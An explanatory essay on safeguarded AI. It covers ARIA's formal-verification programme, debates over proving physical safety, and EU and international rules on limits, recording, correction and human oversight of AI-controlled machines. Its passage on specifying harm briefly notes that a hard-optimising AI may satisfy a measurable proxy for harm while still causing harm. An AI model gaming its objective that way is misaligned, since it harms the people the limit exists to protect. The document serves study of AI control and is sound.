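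By the end of the programme, ARIA hoped to show an AI system outperforming existing operations, with safety guarantees, in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing electricity grids was one candidate.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that commercial AI was improving so fast that he expected it to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that research to software tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely.

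The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical facilities such as power grids. Controllers for physical processes remain on its list of later applications.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the quicker feedback from software, and doesn't say that modelling physical systems proved too hard. The change still postpones the demonstration from which we would have learned the most about physical control. Proving that a firewall blocks a forbidden message is more like checking a pump's maximum than proving that a grid stays stable.

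### Specifying harm

Critics object that nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, may depend on many facts about the reader. Designers can use a measurable substitute for harm, but an AI that optimises hard may satisfy it and still cause harm. The managers of the buildings where BCOOLER ran had trouble listing even the rules for a cooling plant.

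Proponents reply that the specification can often apply to the whole machine. It is very hard to define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but fairly easy to require that the car doesn't hit anyone. Designers can also choose a rule that is stricter than necessary, such as banning a robot from a room while anyone is in it, so that they don't have to define a dangerous movement.

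This approach suits machines with a few obvious dangers. It is weaker for a general assistant, because the strict rules that are easy to write tend to forbid most of its work. A learned definition of harm, as at level 4 of the specifications, would allow more of that work. The verifier could then prove that the AI never does anything the definition classifies as harmful, but the definition could still misclassify some actions.

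AI can suggest rules and look for cases where two versions of a rule disagree. This should improve specifications, though someone still has to decide which version is right.

### When the model is wrong

A proof, like a safety filter, protects people only as far as its model matches the world. *On Controllability of AI (2020)* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This is one of the weaker objections because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, current physics is extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, and the specification can require the AI to stay within them.

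A more serious problem, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, is that we can't work out what is in a particular human cell from the laws of physics alone. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says, figuratively, that modelling biology well enough would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest known cells. To predict whether a new virus will make people ill, a model would have to cover days or weeks in a body with trillions of more complicated cells.

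One reply is to let the DNA synthesiser make only sequences already known to be harmless. This requires much less knowledge of biology, but it would also block many new medicines, because nobody yet knows what their sequences do.

People are hard to model too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without probabilities, and proving safety for all of them. Suppose a pedestrian is just ahead of a car, 1 m to the side of its path, and might step out at 2 m/s. To guarantee that the car has stopped by then, the proof can allow it only half a second. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s², its speed can be at most

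8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.4 m/s,

or under 9 km/h. Drivers pass pedestrians much faster because they expect them to stay on the pavement. The designers could build that expectation into the model, but the guarantee would then fail in exactly the case where the pedestrian needs it.

Another reply is to include the model's own error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues reason, a proof covering n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

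(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee has about a 90% chance of holding for a whole year. Raising this to 99.99% requires an ε of about one in a billion. The risk of harm is lower, because many modelling errors do no damage.

But ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof. By the calculation used for the distillation column, showing from experience alone that ε is as low as one in a billion would take about 30,000 years of error-free running. A thousand identical plants could do it in 30 years, if nothing important changed meanwhile. Engineers can do better by testing parts of the model separately, but they have to assume that the parts fit together as expected.

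Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If measurements stop matching the model, a backup controller takes over, similar to the Simplex architecture. They add that a proof can cover a short period, after which the AI must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Both measures help with gradual changes but are less useful if the first sign of a modelling error is an accident.

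Proponents also make two broader arguments. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is true, and a real advantage over an opaque test result. The second is that if AI becomes capable enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while a proof of safety has to cover them all.

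### The cost of finding and checking proofs

Checking a proof takes little computation, but finding one has usually taken a lot, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest splitting each problem into smaller ones. If a proof has 40 binary choices, a blind search may need to try about a trillion combinations. Two separate proofs with 20 choices each need only about two million in total. This works if the problem can be divided into parts that can be proved separately, which is one reason to design systems for verification from the start.

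Ammann doubts that there will be a convenient proof for some problems, such as showing that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She proposes training a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe. The barrier function in a robot's safety filter is one such function. If the second network makes a mistake, the checker should reject its certificate, so the mistake would cause a delay but wouldn't make the system unsafe.

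AI has made this work faster, and its cost may fall much further. But Hatfield-Dodds argues that verified systems can't compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most of the cost comes at the start, and that later systems could reuse the same models and specifications. Such reuse seems likely for a thousand similar pumps, but less likely for a household robot that encounters new objects every week.

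People also have to check the parts that no proof covers. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. She also notes that an outsider needs a good reason to believe that a proof describes the system in use. For a DNA synthesiser, that could mean inspecting the hardware and checking that nobody has replaced a part since.

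### What engineers have verified

The systems that engineers have verified are mostly small, and the properties are precise:

| System | Size | Property proved | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, the core of an operating system | About 8,700 lines of C code | The code does what its specification requires | Faults in the processor or memory |
| Neural networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system | 45 networks with 300 artificial neurons each | Rules about the advice, such as turning right when an aircraft approaches closely from the left | Wrong sensor readings and the aircraft's later movements |
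| Program extracted from a neural network | One short algorithm | It adds any numbers correctly | Any other task |

The seL4 proof, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Even if effort grew only in proportion to size, proving a million lines of code would take over 2,000 person-years, and Ammann says that proof effort has historically scaled poorly. Still, in a DARPA programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real machines, including a helicopter.

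Researchers checked the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Newer tools can check much larger networks, but often for a narrow property, such as whether the network gives a picture the same label after a tiny change. The adding program comes from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he calls it a toy example.

Engineers also used formal methods on the landing electronics of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. These methods could rule out certain design errors for every permitted input, but not a torn parachute or a broken chip. Physical faults can also undermine verified software, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware underneath.

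All of these are proofs about what a program or network computes. They are strong evidence that a hard limit in software can work as written, including against an attacker, but much weaker evidence that anyone can prove what a powerful AI will cause in the physical world.

### How far useful guarantees can extend

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers and talks suggest. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of the world are uncertain, and see value in partial successes such as verified sensors and remote off switches.

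Proponents and critics disagree about whether safety guarantees can extend beyond narrow processes that engineers already understand well. Proponents expect AI to make modelling and proof so much easier that guarantees can cover medicine, household robots and eventually the climate. Critics expect the models to remain too rough for guarantees to mean much in those areas, even if AI can prove any theorem people give it.

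Faster theorem-proving won't settle the dispute over these proposals, which is mainly about the models of the physical world that the proofs rely on. A better test would be to have a learned controller with a proven limit on physical harm run a real power grid or chemical plant while its operators record every time the model turns out to be wrong. Success there would still reveal little about a household robot, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' example of one that cleans and carries things at home without harming anyone. A proof that this robot will never put bleach where someone might drink it would need a model that covers what is in every bottle and who might open the fridge.

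## What the law and official guidance require

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some machines to stay within a defined limit on what they do. It replaces a directive from 2006 and covers machines with moving parts, such as factory robots, but not aircraft, cars or most household appliances, which have their own laws. A company can sell a robot in Europe without a mathematical proof that it is safe.

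### A legal limit on actions

An annex to the Machinery Regulation includes a health and safety requirement for the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with some autonomy. The control system must not cause such a machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

The movement space is the easier half to enforce. Imagine a robot arm that lifts metal parts off a conveyor belt and packs them into crates while people work nearby. Its manufacturer defines the movement space as everything within 2 metres of the base. If the arm moves outwards at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs

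0.1 × 1.5 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.375 m

to stop, so it has to start braking about 1.6 metres out. The legal limit is thus an outcome constraint, and keeping to it depends on the brakes and the position sensors.

The robot's task is harder to define than its movement space. If the task is "packs metal parts of up to 8 kg into crates", a scale in the gripper can detect a part that is too heavy. But if the robot stacks a crate badly and a part falls on someone the next day, the robot has still stayed within both its task and its movement space.

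The manufacturer decides how broadly to define the task, and a definition such as "handles objects" would rule out almost nothing. The manufacturer must also assess the risks of the intended use and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a vague definition requires a much larger assessment. This discourages very broad definitions only if somebody examines the assessment critically.

Another requirement applies to all machines and comes closer to a hard limit. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning. The packing robot could learn a better grip, but neither it nor the factory's staff could raise its speed limit near people.

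The Machinery Regulation requires that faults and errors in the control system's logic not lead to dangerous situations. It doesn't require a separate device to enforce the limits on an AI system, but a manufacturer would struggle to show that a large neural network meets the requirement on its own, so in practice the rule favours using one.

Under a general exception, if the state of the art makes it impossible to meet a requirement's objective, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. This should rarely matter for the movement space, because engineers have limited the reach of robot arms for decades. But a manufacturer could argue that nobody yet knows how to fully enforce the boundary of an open-ended task.

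### Recording and correction

Software that performs a safety function in a self-evolving machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for one year after collection. For all machines, a log of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover five years after each upload.

Such records could supply the counts missing from the accounts of Google's cooling plants and the Yokkaichi column. But they are kept only to show a national authority that the machine meets the requirements, when the authority gives a reason for asking. This rule gives researchers and other manufacturers no right to them.

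How much detail to record is also open. If the packing robot's safety software checks the arm's position 100 times a second, it makes 2.9 million checks in an eight-hour day. The manufacturer could record all of them or only those that stopped the arm. A record of stops alone would show how often the arm was stopped, but not how often it came within a centimetre of the limit.

The last special duty is that it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it inherently safe. The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify who makes the correction, how quickly, or whether correction means stopping the arm or installing new software. It also doesn't require anyone to approve the machine's actions in advance.

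Under separate rules on stopping, a stop command takes priority over a start command, and an emergency stop must work in every operating mode without creating further risks. A manufacturer can leave out the emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk. This exception is sensible because stopping some machines abruptly is dangerous.

### Which machines need an outside assessment

For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own work and declares that the machine meets the requirements. A summary by the European Parliament lists six higher-risk categories that need a third party. Four are conventional products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two concern machine learning:

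- safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function;
- machines with such a system built in, but only in respect of that system.

The manufacturer can have an independent body examine a sample of the design, approve its whole quality system, or examine each machine individually. The body can't have designed or sold the product, and its staff's pay can't depend on the results.

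Suppose the packing robot has three relevant parts:

| Part | Job | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement planner, a neural network that keeps learning | Chooses grips and paths | The manufacturer |
| Camera system, a neural network that recognises people | Slows the arm when someone comes near | An independent body, if the network counts as self-evolving |
| Laser scanner with fixed rules, bought from a supplier | Stops the arm when a person enters the zone | The supplier, if it follows approved standards that cover all the requirements, otherwise an independent body |

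The planner is the least predictable part, but it may not need outside assessment because its job is to pack crates, not to protect people. This is reasonable if the scanner and the movement limit work whatever the planner does. It also encourages manufacturers to keep safety functions simple and separate, which is good engineering. But no outsider then has to examine the planner for harm that the scanner can't detect, such as harm from the badly stacked crate.

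The table also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, says the Machinery Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term, and that it covers much more than many technologists might assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning after sale, so the manufacturer could freeze the camera network before delivery and avoid both the outside assessment and the special duty to stay within the task and movement space. On a wide reading, it covers any behaviour that came from training.

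The wide reading addresses the danger better, because a network that has stopped learning can still fail to recognise a crouching worker. But it would require an independent body to assess many simple products with a small trained component. A cautious manufacturer would assume the wide reading until a court or official guidance settles the question.

An assessor examines the robot as it is that day, but the robot may change after sale. The manufacturer's risk assessment must therefore include hazards from the ways the manufacturer intends the robot's behaviour to evolve. If the factory's owner makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan, and it creates a new hazard and requires new guards or protective devices, the owner takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Replacing the planner with a language model might be such a change.

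### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a law from 2024, approaches safety through the people who supervise AI. Its Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible while the system is in use. As adopted in 2024, it requires that supervisors be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
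- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. An automated insulin pump can therefore keep adjusting doses while its user sleeps, as long as the oversight is otherwise adequate.

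The manufacturer judges what is adequate. It can build measures into the system or describe measures for the user to carry out. It also decides what information the supervisor sees and has to choose the safe state.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They were due to apply from August 2026 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The current dates are:

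| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the limit on task and movement space |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as AI safety components in electricity and water supply |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent new rules for AI in machinery |

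A manufacturer that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new rules, until it significantly changes the design. An insulin pump model first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Article 14.

### Two laws in one robot

Before July 2026, both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would have applied directly to the packing robot's camera system. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so Article 14 no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on oversight, quality management and reporting serious incidents. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP,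 describes the regulation as now being the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety in the writing of standards, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The change would help manufacturers, who would no longer have to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same robot. But the requirements for AI in machinery don't exist yet, and their strength will depend on what the European Commission writes. The Commission has to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, but it can word the requirements differently.

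The manufacturer of a packing robot that goes on sale in March 2027 has to keep the arm within its defined task and space, protect its safety settings and enable the records. If the camera network counts as self-evolving, an independent body assesses it. By August 2028, newly sold robots should also have to meet the new oversight rules for the camera system, which is a safety component.

Those rules may not apply to the planner. The Digital Omnibus explains that AI doesn't perform a safety function if it is meant only for automation or to improve performance, and that the provider determines the intended purpose. The manufacturer has an interest in describing the planner as automation. But the definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people, and a planner that could swing an 8 kg part towards someone's head might qualify on that ground.

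### Guidance on AI in critical infrastructure

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is non-binding guidance for the people who run equipment rather than those who sell it. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, for example at a power station or water works. CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote the guidance with other American agencies and counterparts from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

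The firmest statement in the guidance from CISA and its partners is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for equipment that controls physical processes. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own, and that it can make up plausible but false information that misleads the people in charge.

They describe small predictive models running close to the equipment, for instance to detect faults, while language models usually run in the business offices, possibly on data exported from the plant. They also encourage plants to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the control network. A model with no route back to the equipment cannot act on it directly, which is the strictest hard limit possible. The model can still cause harm if an operator believes a false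 report from it and opens the wrong valve.

It isn't always clear what counts as a safety decision. The agents' requests at the Swedish timber kiln might look like ordinary production decisions, but they affect safety if a limit is wrong or a sensor drifts. An operator who follows the guidance has to determine which decisions count as safety decisions at each plant.

For AI in general, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. This advice doesn't rule out systems like Google's cooling software. A person who approves every command also adds a delay, so the practical choice for fast processes is to leave the response to conventional automation and use AI for slower decisions.

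In their guidance, CISA and its partners also call for a way to return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They suggest training staff to counter the loss of manual skills, for instance by teaching them to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they buy AI, they should negotiate the conditions under which they can switch it off, and vendors should tell them about signs that it may act inappropriately. According to the guidance, a robust record of AI decisions may be hard to produce even where the law requires one, which suggests that the European recording duty will take work to meet.

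### Functional-safety standards for AI

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as safety instrumented systems. Its main standard, IEC 61508, predates modern machine learning. Engineers following it specify what software must do and check the code against that specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a person in a camera image. The standard advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

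ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the international standards bodies published in January 2024, begins to fill the gap. It classifies AI by its relation to the safety function:

| Use of AI | Example in the packing robot |
|---|---|
| Inside the safety function | The camera network that slows the arm |
| As a tool for developing the safety function | AI that helps write the scanner's software |
| Outside it, but able to affect it | A planner that often swings the arm towards people, so the scanner has to act more often |
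| Outside it, and separate enough to have no effect | Software that predicts when the belt needs maintenance |

The third row is easy to overlook. If a new planner triggers the scanner 50 times a day instead of once a month, the scanner needs to be much more reliable to give the same protection, although nobody has changed it.

The report also distinguishes three cases: existing safety methods work for the AI technology as they are, they work with additional measures, or nobody yet knows a sufficient set of measures. The engineers have to decide which case applies and justify their choice. As a technical report, the document offers information and methods but sets no requirements.

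Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples, but was still in draft in 2025. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and its publication wouldn't by itself give manufacturers any legal advantage in Europe. That advantage comes from harmonised standards, which European bodies write and the EU officially lists. A machine that complies with them counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover.

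### Vague terms, late standards and oversight on paper

Defenders of broad legal terms usually argue that one law has to cover everything from circular saws to robots, and a speed limit that suits a packing arm would not suit a tunnelling machine. American rules for insulin controllers let the manufacturer set the maximum dose for much the same reason. European law sets the aim and leaves the numerical limits to harmonised standards.

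This defence is only as good as the standards, which are late. The Digital Omnibus cites their delay as a reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, because companies would otherwise face higher costs and countries might apply the rules differently. The Machinery Regulation was not postponed, so manufacturers may have to meet its requirements before the matching standards are ready.

Until there are harmonised standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but the AI Act standards are late. In the meantime, Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and also to consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss their deadline, the Commission can write specifications itself. Until standards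 or specifications are in place, two competent manufacturers could define quite different limits for the same robot and both believe they had complied.

Another objection is that human oversight can be documented but ineffective, as with the stop button at Buncefield, which was not connected. Even a working button can be useless. If the packing robot's arm is half a metre from a worker and moving at 1.5 m/s, it reaches the worker in a third of a second, before a supervisor could notice the danger and press the button. A manufacturer could therefore provide the button and describe the supervisor's duties in the manual while adding almost no protection.

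Defenders of Article 14 can point out that it requires *effective* oversight and specifically mentions overreliance on machines. The Machinery Regulation does more to discourage reliance on constant human monitoring. It treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, and requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. A manufacturer who relied on a person watching a robot arm all day would have trouble meeting either requirement.

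A factory could test its oversight by staging faults, such as a dummy that the camera system fails to recognise, and counting how often the supervisor stops the arm in time. Article 14 doesn't prescribe such a test. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers, where applicable, to enable users to test a machine's safety functions. The factory could therefore use the same dummy to check whether the laser scanner stops the arm when both the camera and the supervisor have missed it.
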